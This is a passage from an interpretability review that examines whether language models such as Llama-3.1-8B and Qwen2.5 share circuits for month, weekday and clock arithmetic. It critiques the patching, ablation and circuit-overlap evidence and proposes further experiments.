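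| Two-digit subtraction | 92–96% | 20% |

They take this as a sign that sequences, addition and subtraction share circuits. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each circuit had 80 to 100 components, so the experiment removed many important heads at once, and the model may have lost abilities that have nothing to do with numbers. Removing random heads controlled for the amount of damage, but not for how important the heads are in general. Testing the damaged model on capital cities would have helped show whether it had lost unrelated abilities.

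A successor head also can't add six months to August by itself, because it moves an item one step and has no input for the offset, whereas the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B combine two inputs. So the older work is more direct evidence for a shared numbering of months and numbers than for a shared adder.

### Addition where nobody has written a sum

More recent work has found that the parts of a model that do arithmetic are also active in ordinary text. Researchers can look for these parts by training a simplified copy of the model's MLPs, in which each feature is active on only a small share of words. They can then trace how the features affect one another and check which texts activate each one.

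With this method, researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it raises the scores of answers ending in 5. The same feature is active in text that contains no plus sign, such as a table of astronomical observations in which the model had to predict when a measurement would end. The measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had taken 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45.

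The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The citation is therefore much better evidence than the astronomical table, where they only observed that the feature was active. The table is closer to clock arithmetic, but its minutes don't pass 60.

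Claude 3.5 Haiku can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but when the text shows that a multiplication follows, they also activate features that lead to 27. Add-then-convert requires something similar, because Llama must not output the sum before it wraps around. It is still unknown how Claude detects that a citation calls for addition and how it selects the numbers to add.

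GPT-2 Small has features of this kind too. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* began with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the missing digits should be greater than 11. One feature that promotes larger numbers on this prompt is also active before the largest values in lists of prices, percentages and measurements. Another looks like a successor feature for last digits. It responds to numbers ending in 1 and promotes numbers ending in 2, and in ordinary text it is active before a 2 in numbered lists, dates and timestamps.

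Goodfire chose these examples by hand, and several features were active in texts that didn't match their measured effects on the answer. One feature affected the answer only when the starting year ended in 11, but in ordinary text it was active before many other small numbers. It is therefore safer to treat these features as possible shared parts.

### Counting down to the end of a sentence

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied a different kind of quantity: how much text is left to write. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of Llama-3.1-8B, for sentences of a fixed length, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". Copying the activation just after the number from a prompt with a shorter length made the model ready to end the sentence early. This stopped working after layer 18. (The match with the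 addition layer in the 8B model is a coincidence, since the larger model has 80 layers.)

Three attention heads in layer 18 read the length from that position. One is most active early in the sentence, one begins to respond around the middle, and one peaks near the end. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length, whatever that length is.

The same heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and had it predict where a third would end. When they replaced the activations at the closing marks with those from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The model had evidently stored each string's length at its closing mark.

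An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with their keys. Here the keys encode the target length and the queries encode the current position. Both lie along similar curves, aligned so that the match is usually closest when the current position equals the target length. The same arrangement has appeared in a model from another developer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps determine when to break a line of fixed width.

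Lengths in words, characters and DNA bases also share a scale. The researchers matched each length in one unit to the length in another unit with the most similar key, and the matched lengths lay close to a straight line (*r*² between 0.93 and 0.97). This resembles how Llama-3.1-8B puts months and hours on one number scale. But the countdown heads compare a position with a goal and don't have to add two amounts or wrap around.

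Dunefsky and colleagues then made probes from the heads' outputs and ran them on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. The probes were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and table cells. They were also active in haikus in chatbot conversations. However, the researchers selected these examples by hand and didn't switch the heads off in these texts, so the evidence for sharing is much stronger for the fixed-length sentences and repeated strings.

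### Why would training favour reuse?

The usual explanation for sharing is that a model has limited parameters and saves some by using one part for several tasks. If this were the only reason, larger models might share less. But Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 12 billion parameters, which have plenty of room for separate lists of days and months. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because larger models also learn more from their training text. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same three or four cycles and measure how much they share.

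A different explanation is that a network learns one task first, then reuses the part it has learned because that is the quickest way to improve on the next task. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, observed this in a small transformer with two attention layers and one MLP. It had to add modulo 59, where either number could be a variable defined earlier in the prompt. For instance, given c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, it had to answer 36 for b + 19.

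The network learned to add plain numbers in roughly the first 5,000 training steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400, as its attention heads began to find the number assigned to each variable. Around step 15,000, it learned to handle variables in positions that the training data had left out.

The finished network uses one adder for sums written with plain numbers and sums written with variables. If b is 3, "b + 4" and "3 + 4" produce almost the same activation just before the MLP. Exoo and colleagues also ran the adder alone, giving it the two numbers in the form the second attention layer produces, and it got 99.94% of all sums right. Sharing the adder also helped the network generalise. The network got 99.4% on number pairs that training had excluded both as plain numbers and through variables.

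Their mathematical analysis suggests why the network connected variables to the existing adder. Suppose the MLP can already add, but the attention heads can't yet look up variables. Given "b = 17" and the sum b + 19, the MLP receives 19 but little other useful information. Since it can already add, supplying 17 would raise the score of the correct answer, 36, more than any other change. Training therefore increases attention to the 17 in "b = 17". The number changes from one prompt to the next, but the right one always follows the variable named in the sum, so the network learns to match variables. In their simplified model, Exoo and colleagues prove that a single training step is enough to start this process.

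The same reasoning could apply to Llama. If it could already add 8 and 6 when it began to learn month arithmetic, any change that made "August" send an 8 to the existing adder would have helped immediately. A separate month adder would have been useless until many weights had changed together.

The comparison is limited because the small network had only one MLP, which made sharing more likely, though its 512 neurons could have split into separate groups. The network could also copy the 17 from the prompt, whereas "six months after August" contains no 8, so Llama must have learned that August is the eighth month.

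Two other experiments fit the idea that the order of learning matters. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers placed a trained addition network inside a larger untrained one, then trained the whole on addition and subtraction. The resulting network used the addition circuits extensively for both tasks. A one-layer transformer that learned addition and subtraction modulo 79 together from the start instead seems to have used one main frequency for addition and another for subtraction. The signal for subtraction was weak, and the two experiments differ in many other ways, so they are only slight evidence that order matters.

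Models also don't always reuse their parts where it would help. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B doesn't systematically reuse its components even within plain addition. Its circuits changed as the numbers grew, and its accuracy fell steeply between some problem sizes. If a model has no single adder for all plain sums, it has less that clock and calendar arithmetic could reuse.

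Checkpoints saved during training would allow a direct test of the order-of-learning explanation. If that explanation is right, the model should learn plain addition before month arithmetic, and its accuracy on months should rise at about the time patching first shows that "August" supplies an 8 to the adder. If the model instead learned month arithmetic first, using separate neurons, and only later began using the shared ones, pressure to save parameters would be the better explanation.

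## Can tasks share a computation without sharing neurons?

Part of the evidence for a shared adder in Llama-3.1-8B is that the same 28 neurons matter in every task. In November 2026, Desai and Pendharkar reported that when they searched for each task's neurons separately in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found little overlap between the sets, but activations from one task could still repair the model's answers on another.

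### Separate sets for seven cycles

The questions covered nine cycles: months, weekdays, clock positions, seasons, compass bearings, digits, letters of the alphabet, musical note letters, and chessboard files (columns). The answer to each question was the item one or two steps forwards or backwards from a given item. The prompts listed the cycle in order, specified which direction counted as positive and included worked examples.

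Desai and Pendharkar kept a cycle only if the model's accuracy was at least ten percentage points above chance and a circle fitted to some wordings also fitted others. Qwen met both conditions on every cycle except seasons and compass bearings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met the accuracy condition on four cycles and both conditions on three.

For each cycle that passed, the researchers looked for a small set of MLP neurons that could reproduce most of one layer's effect at the last word position. In Qwen they used layer 20, near where the components that most affected the answer tended to peak. They trained an on/off switch for each neuron and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the layer's effect on the correct answer's lead (a sufficiency score of 0.8).

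All seven Qwen sets reached 0.8 on the prompts used to choose them, but only three stayed above 0.8 on new wordings. The other four may contain neurons that are specific to particular phrasings, which would make the tasks look more different than they are.

The median Jaccard similarity between two tasks' sets of neurons was 0.122. Two sets of 100 with that similarity would share about 22 neurons. Desai and Pendharkar don't give the sizes of their sets, but random sets would overlap this much only if each contained more than a fifth of the layer.

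### Repairing a month question with weekday activations

Suppose weekdays are the source task and months the target, and the question is "What month is one month after April?". The researchers first measure how far the logit for "May" is above the highest logit for a wrong month. They then switch off the weekday neurons and measure this lead again. Finally, they give those same neurons their activations from a weekday question and measure it a third time. The restoration score is

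*R* = (*M*_p − *M*_a) / (*M*_f − *M*_a)

where *M*_f is the lead in the full model, *M*_a the lead after the ablation and *M*_p the lead after the patch. A score of 1 means complete repair, 0 means none, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse.

The weekday question, or donor, has to start at about the same point in its cycle as the month question. If January and Monday are both numbered 0, April is 3/12 = 0.25 of the way through the year, and the closest weekday is Wednesday, at 2/7 = 0.29 of the way through the week. The matched donor is therefore "one day after Wednesday". A mismatched donor has a different step, such as "two days before Wednesday".

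As an invented example, suppose "May" leads by 5 logits in the full model and by 2 after the ablation. If the matched donor raises the lead to 4.4, *R* is (4.4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.8. If the mismatched donor raises it to 2.6, *R* is 0.2, so the difference in *R* between the donors is 0.6.

The average difference across all 42 ordered pairs of the seven tasks was 0.651, with a 95% interval from 0.474 to 0.838. Desai and Pendharkar made 161 comparisons, but averaged them within each pair because the comparisons reused the same seven sets of neurons. They also left out questions on which the ablation lowered the lead by less than 0.05 logits.

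The result shows that the step in the donor question matters, but the choice of mismatched donors limits what else we can conclude. The researchers took the first available wrong step from the list −2, −1, +1, +2, so they normally paired a question about one or two steps forwards with a donor that went two steps back. Only the backward questions compared one step with two in the same direction, so much of the average could come from the difference between forwards and backwards.

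### Are the neurons really separate?

Desai and Pendharkar conclude that sets of neurons with little overlap can support repair across tasks. But they patch the source task's neurons, which can repair the target task only if switching those neurons off damaged it. The model must therefore use the weekday neurons to some extent when it answers the month question, even though the search for month neurons left most of them out. A simpler reading is that both tasks use a larger group of neurons, and each search found a different part of it.

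The neurons in both sets could account for all the damage and all the repair. Repeating the experiment without changing those neurons would test this. The available evidence is slightly against it, because pairs of tasks that shared more neurons did not show clearly better transfer.

A search for the smallest sufficient set may also find just one of several equivalent sets. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for two circuits for the same task while penalising overlap. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. Each circuit on its own answered 100% of the task's questions correctly.

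That study shows how different two circuits for one task can be, but not how different they usually are. In a more ordinary comparison, Li and Subramani applied two standard search methods to the same task and got neuron sets with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.16. A score of 0.122 between different tasks is not much lower, so it is weak evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms. But 0.122 isn't negligible, since Li and Subramani found almost no neuron overlap between most pairs of different tasks. The best baseline for Qwen would be the overlap between repeated searches on the same task, which Desai and Pendharkar could compute because they ran each search with three random seeds.

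A more direct test would keep only the weekday neurons in layer 20 and ask month questions. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses this kind of test and divides the result by how well the target task's own circuit performs. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models that process both images and text. The image and text versions of tasks such as counting objects shared only 18% of their components on average. But the researchers could swap the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the two versions with little loss in performance. Swapping the components that read the image or the text itself worked no better than using random ones.

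Exchange tests can also detect tasks that are separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after a different cue. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the circuits the researchers then extracted differed in both their parts and what they could do.

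### High overlap between two language tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found much more overlap between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The first is the two-name task from the debate over DAS, in which the model must name the person who receives a gift. In the second, the model reads about three objects of different colours and must name the colour of one. In both tasks, the model must choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it. Of the 32 attention heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both, a Jaccard similarity of 0.78.

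The name task also uses three heads that direct later heads' attention away from the wrong name, and a fourth that lowers the wrong name's score directly. On the colour task, these four heads gave no useful signal, and the model got only 49.6% of the questions right. When Merullo and colleagues made the four heads attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

This gain is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the heads information about which colours were wrong. The later copying heads provide better evidence of sharing. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, as one would predict from their role in the name task.

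The 78% and Qwen's 0.122 are hard to compare because the first counts whole attention heads and the second counts single neurons. Using one of their search methods, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks had an average similarity of 0.56 even between different tasks. But Merullo and colleagues note that a published GPT-2 Small circuit for judging which number is greater has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit.

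### Why Llama looks different

The neuron counts from Feucht and colleagues imply far more overlap than Desai and Pendharkar found. All 16 month neurons are among the 28 addition neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is 16/28 = 0.57. For months and hours, a pair more like those compared in Qwen, the similarity is between 0.45 and 0.62 based on these counts.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose neurons. Feucht and colleagues included every neuron with a large enough share of its output in a task's answer subspace. If several neurons had the same function, they could all qualify, whereas a search for the smallest sufficient set would tend to drop some of them.

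The layer may matter even more. Desai and Pendharkar searched layer 14 of Llama, but Feucht and colleagues found that the offset reaches the last word position at layer 15 and the addition happens at layer 18. If the instruction-tuned Llama works like the base model, neurons at the last position in layer 14 can't yet add the offset to the starting item. The ten Llama comparisons therefore have little bearing on the 28 neurons.

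Layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers is about three quarters of the way through the model. At a similar depth, Llama has already computed the sum and is forming the ring of answers. Qwen's sets might therefore help turn a result into the name of a month or a weekday, which requires different knowledge for each cycle. In that case, low overlap between the sets would not rule out a shared adder in an earlier layer. Patching plain sums into Qwen's month questions at every layer would show whether Qwen has a shared adder.

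Qwen may also not need an adder to answer its questions. The prompt lists the months, so the model can find "April" and copy the word after it. Feucht and colleagues gave no list and used offsets of up to two full cycles, so copying a neighbouring item would help much less.

Longer offsets without a list would be a better test of whether Qwen adds. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports that when models solved arithmetic problems written in words, their accuracy was near zero on problems that barely engaged the circuit they used for sums in digits. If Qwen uses a general adder for months, that adder's activity should likewise help predict which month questions it gets right in that test.

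### A rotation, an offset or an answer?

Even if the repair is real, the experiment doesn't show what the activations contribute. They could carry a rotation around the circle, the offset ("one step forwards"), or a push towards an answer at a particular place in the cycle. Comparing matched and mismatched donors doesn't distinguish these possibilities. "One day after Wednesday" has the right offset for "one month after April", but its answer, Thursday, is also at about the same point in the week as May is in the year.

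A rotation by a fixed angle seems the least likely shared computation. One step is 30° for months but about 51° for weekdays, so a weekday donor would turn the month too far. Desai and Pendharkar measured how each set of neurons would move points on its task's circle, after converting angles into steps. If the tasks shared a rotation, pairs with similar movements should transfer best, but the correlation between similarity and transfer was only 0.031. The low correlation is weak evidence against rotation, because they measured movement in a single plane and the measurements may be noisy.

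One of Desai and Pendharkar's controls could distinguish an offset from an answer. It uses a donor with the correct offset but an answer half a cycle away, such as "one day after Saturday" for the April question. They report this donor's score only averaged with those of the mismatched donor and a random set of neurons. The matched donor scored 0.252 higher than that average.

Most of this advantage comes from the matched donor's lead over the mismatched donor. The matched donor leads the three controls by an average of 0.252, so its leads add up to 3 × 0.252 = 0.756. Its lead over the mismatched donor is 0.651, which leaves 0.105 for the other two controls, or about 0.05 each on average.

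If the random neurons restored little, the half-cycle donor must have worked about as well as the matched one, or better. That would suggest that the chosen neurons carry an offset rather than an answer. If the random neurons restored nearly as much as the matched donor, the repair depended little on which neurons were chosen, and the gap of 0.651 came mainly from harm from the mismatched donor. Separate scores for the two controls would show which explanation is right.

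A better control would use a donor for which each explanation predicts a different month. For example, one could switch off the weekday neurons during "one month after April" and insert their activations from "two days after Saturday":

| What the activations carry | Month that should gain |
|---|---|
| An offset of two steps | June |
| A rotation of two sevenths of a turn | July |
| The answer's place in the cycle (Monday, the first day) | January |
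| The pre-wrap sum, 6 + 2 = 8, with Monday as 1 | August |

The experimenter would have to record all twelve months' scores, because *R* measures only the correct answer's lead. Repeating the test with other starting months would make it more reliable. An offset should favour a month that shifts with the starting month, whereas an answer or a sum should always favour the same month.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used this kind of check on Google's Gemma-2 9B. When shown examples with answers one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, the model learned to continue the pattern, answering 7 for 3 + 3. Replacing the outputs of six attention heads with their outputs on ordinary sums lowered the model's accuracy on this task from 86% to 0%, and it went back to giving the ordinary sum every time.

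The researchers then added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to prompts in which the model only had to repeat a digit. For each of the ten digits, they recorded how the score of every possible answer changed. The favoured answer changed with the input, with 3 leading to 4 and 7 to 8, as expected if the heads together carry an offset of one.

Switching off the same six heads also greatly reduced the model's accuracy at shifting letters two places along the alphabet and at moving multiple-choice answers from A to B. Some accuracy remained on both tasks, so other parts of the model must also contribute to those shifts.

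## Does the model have a general concept of a cycle?

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays and hours, but it also uses them for plain sums, which never wrap around. A general concept of a cycle would therefore require more than shared neurons for addition. The table lists five things such a concept could require and how Llama does on each.

| Requirement | Example | Llama-3.1-8B |
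|---|---|---|
| A closed order | January follows December | Met |
| Distances that respect the closure | December is as close to January as to November | Met for the names, unmet where the model adds |
| One operation for all cycles | The same parts handle months and hours | Met for adding forwards, untested for wrapping around |
| An adjustable period | Changing 12 to 24 changes only where the count restarts | Unmet for written remainder questions, untested inside the model |
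| Extension to new cycles | Counting in a nine-day week | Untested for arithmetic |

A closed order is the least demanding requirement, since a model could meet it by memorising which month follows each of the twelve, including that January follows December. Llama has at least a closed order, because it can usually count past the end of a year, week or day when the offset is at most one cycle.

### How far is December from January?

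December and January are neighbours on the ring of month names. But at layer 18, where the model adds, "one month after January" gives 2 and "six months after August" gives 14. Both mean February, so they would be at the same point on a true cycle, yet the model keeps them twelve steps apart. The ring of answers does not appear until a few layers later.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether distances on this later ring match distances between the model's outputs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 weekday questions and 84 month questions and recorded the activation at the last word position in layer 28. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer to get one point per day or month, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the points.

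They fitted a second curve to the outputs, using the average probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. The distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* was

*d*(*p*, *q*) = √(½ Σ(√*p*ᵢ − √*q*ᵢ)²)

This distance is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. For example, the distance from 90% Tuesday and 10% Wednesday to 10% Tuesday and 90% Wednesday is 0.63. The researchers added up the distances over many small steps to get the length of each curve.

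Lengths along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with lengths along the output curve, at 0.89 and 0.53. Part of the closer match is to be expected, because both curves pass through the days in the same order, so length along each grows with the number of days passed. If the days were evenly spaced on each curve, the correlation would be perfect however else the curves differed.

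Wurgaft and colleagues also steered the model from one answer to another in 50 small steps. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it's unsurprising that the model gave those answers. It's more interesting that the probabilities changed smoothly between one day and the next.

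### A smooth ring or seven separate states?

This smoothness seems to contradict the jumps that Gupta and colleagues found when they steered at layer 2. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small move around the ring had 3.7 times as much effect on layer 28 halfway between two days as at one of the days. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

The two results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, and found that steering the starting day at layer 2 produced abrupt changes, while steering the answer at layer 28 produced smooth ones. A change at layer 2 passes through most of the network, which can move a point between two days towards one of them. After layer 28, only a few layers remain, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday splits the probability between the two. Such a split doesn't mean the model represents a time between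 Tuesday and Wednesday.

The points between days might represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in the direction of one of the two days. When the sentence named days two apart, the activation's distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while its angle from the nearest day barely changed. Neighbouring days were too close together on the ring to give a clear result.

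They also looked for activations between days in 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. At first, the points for each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removed any shift that the preceding text caused equally in all days. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters.

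Excluding the words for the seven days from the output weakened the pattern but didn't remove it, which suggests that the jumps don't come only from the model having a separate word for each day. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks the states that a model normally uses.

A model that represents the days of the week as seven separate states could still have a concept of a cycle. A week has seven days and nothing between them, so seven states in a closed order are enough to represent it. Continuity matters more for clock time, because 23:59 on Monday is a minute before Tuesday.

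### Does clock time fill the gaps between days?

Engels and colleagues suggested that it does. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. If the ring of weekdays represents time continuously, late Monday should lie close to early Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave an exact time. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so if a day's usual position stood for noon, 23:00 would be 11/24 of the way to the next day, a shift of 20° to 27°. Early and late times shifted the activation in the expected directions, but by 6.3° at most, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

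The model did represent the hour, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring, and steering along the ring barely changed the predicted hour. The ring is therefore not a continuous timeline on which Monday night leads into Tuesday morning.

### Adding is shared, but wrapping around may not be

The 28 neurons meet the requirement of one operation only in a limited sense. They perform addition across tasks, but addition is not specific to cycles. Converting 14 to February is what makes the task cyclic, and nobody has yet found where Llama does this or whether it uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and hours.

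Feucht and colleagues also didn't look inside the model for a variable that holds the length of the cycle, so their work doesn't establish whether the model uses an adjustable period. Llama's poor results on written remainder questions don't rule one out, because the word "month" might set an internal period to 12 even if the notation "mod 12" doesn't.

### Rings learned from a prompt

A model can also form a ring for a cycle that was absent from its training data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" around an invented ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of pairs of neighbouring words, without describing the ring. As the list grew, the words' activations formed a ring in the invented order. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite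 each other by layer 26.

The model also learned to predict which words could come next. With a ring of ten words, the distances between neighbouring words were smallest shortly before the predictions improved sharply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model can do the task because it rearranges its representations.

A similar test used the seven weekdays in a shuffled order. In layer 21, the first two PCA directions still showed a ring in the normal weekday order, and the third and fourth showed a ring in the shuffled order. But with enough examples, Llama's predictions followed the shuffled order. So Llama can represent two cyclic orders of the same seven words at once, and the more prominent one doesn't necessarily determine its answer.

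*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model can produce both the predictions and the geometry without understanding the arrangement. An induction circuit is a pair of attention-head types that together repeat earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In these prompts, repeating earlier pairs is enough to predict a valid neighbour.

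Arditi tested this on a four-by-four grid of words, where the prompt was a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B normally assigned about 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. This fell to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 30% without the 32 heads that most strongly attend to the previous word. Removing 32 random heads lowered it only to about 85%. The grid still appeared in the activations after removing the induction heads, but not after removing the previous-word heads.

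The previous-word heads may create the geometry by mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Arditi gave each word on the grid a random vector, added the average of its neighbours' vectors, and got a clear grid. The same step would produce a ring. If *n* words lie on a ring and word *i* starts with the random vector **e**ᵢ, mixing gives

**e**ᵢ + ½(**e**ᵢ₋₁ + **e**ᵢ₊₁)

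This multiplies a wave that completes *k* cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2π*k*/*n*). With ten words, the factor is 1.81 for one cycle, 1.31 for two and 0 for five. The slowest waves become the strongest and place the words on a circle, as they do for months in the word counts. The effect would be weaker in the ring experiment, where the prompt listed separate pairs and only the second word of each pair was sure to follow a neighbour.

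Mixing doesn't fully explain the results either. The previous-word heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Still, mixing is a good reason not to treat a ring learned from a prompt as evidence for a concept of a cycle, because a model that has only copied pairs could form the same ring.

### Can a model count on an invented arrangement?

A stricter test is to ask the model for something the prompt never showed, such as the word two steps away. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, did this with lines and grids of unrelated words. The prompt contained a long walk through the arrangement, followed by up to ten examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word.

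Four open models, three of them versions of Google's Gemma 3, did poorly even though their activations reflected the arrangement. One of their better results was about 40% on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt instead gave each word's coordinates, some models got over 75% on that grid, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning the model has them but can't use them for the new task.

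The reasoning models tested, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. They had some success with lines but failed on grids. When the coordinates were stated, the Gemini models got almost everything right. Much stronger models have since appeared.

None of these arrangements was a ring, so the study didn't test wrap-around. Wurgaft and colleagues came closest with a cylinder, which is closed in one dimension. They arranged 81 words on it, nine around and nine along. After a walk of 2,048 words, Llama-3.1-8B gave more than 80% of its probability to valid neighbours. Steering could move its prediction around the cylinder while leaving the position along it almost unchanged. But the task was again to name a neighbour, which an induction circuit can do without counting or wrapping.

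Desai and Pendharkar tested something close to an invented cycle by treating the files of a chessboard as a loop, so that a follows h. But Qwen could answer most of their questions by copying from the list in the prompt.

No one seems to have published a test of addition in an invented week of, say, nine days. Researchers could give a model nine made-up day names with their numbers, listed in scrambled order so that it can't just move along the list, and ask for the day six days after the seventh. The sum is 13, and subtracting 9 gives the fourth day. The model would have to answer without writing out its working, since it could otherwise do the subtraction on the page.

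In a made-up cycle of nine, the names and the period would both be unfamiliar, so the experiment also needs cycles of seven and twelve with made-up names. If the model fails on all three, the names are probably the problem. If it fails only on the cycle of nine, it probably lacks a rule that works for any period.

### A concept of quantity or a concept of a cycle?

On one reading of the evidence, Llama has an abstract concept of quantity and separate facts about calendars and clocks. It can treat August, 08:00 and 8 as the same amount and add six to any of them, but it has learned separately that 14 means February and that 26 means 02:00. The shared neurons fit this reading well, because they work the same way for sums that don't wrap around.

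On the other reading, the rings and the conversion together amount to a concept of a cycle. The rings provide the closed order, the adder provides the movement, and the conversion brings the result back into range. The model would not need to rotate around a circle to have this concept, since modular addition is usually defined as adding and then taking the remainder. A person who counts to 14 and subtracts 12 still understands the calendar.

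The disagreement is therefore mainly about how Llama converts the sum. If it uses one rule that takes a sum and a period, the second reading is right in a strong sense. If it uses a separate table for each calendar, it has the parts needed for three familiar cycles but no general concept that covers a fourth. The current evidence somewhat favors tables, because accuracy drops as sums grow and the model can't reliably use a period written in the prompt. But both results could also come from a general rule that works imperfectly or that only familiar words can activate.

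The two readings predict different results for the nine-day week and for a patch that changes only the period. An example for the patch is "four hours after 14:00", where the sum is 18 and the correct answer is 18:00.

| Experiment | Separate tables | One rule with an adjustable period |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-day week, sum of 5 | Often correct, if the model can use the new names | Correct |
| Nine-day week, sum of 13 | No reliable answer, since no table links 13 to the fourth day | Fourth day |
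| The same question after adding a tenth day | No orderly change | Third day |
| Period from a month question copied into the hour question | Still 18:00, or a switch to a month name | 06:00, since 18 − 12 = 6 |
| Period from a weekday question copied into the hour question | Still 18:00, or a switch to a weekday name | 04:00, since 18 − 14 = 4 |

Under both readings, the model could compute 13 in the nine-day week. Copying its internal result into a plain sum would test whether it does. If the plain sum then gives 13 but the model can't name the day, it has extended the addition to the new cycle but not the conversion of the sum into a day.

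The period patch is harder because nobody knows where the model keeps the period, or whether it represents the period separately from the kind of answer. Researchers could use distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace where patching changes the answer from 18:00 to 06:00 without changing the sum. A question about a 12-hour clock would be a better source for the patch than a month question, because both have a period of 12 but only the clock question has hours as answers. The researchers would then have to test the subspace on sums and periods not used to find it. If a subspace trained only on periods of 12 and 24 also worked for 7, that would be strong evidence for a general rule.
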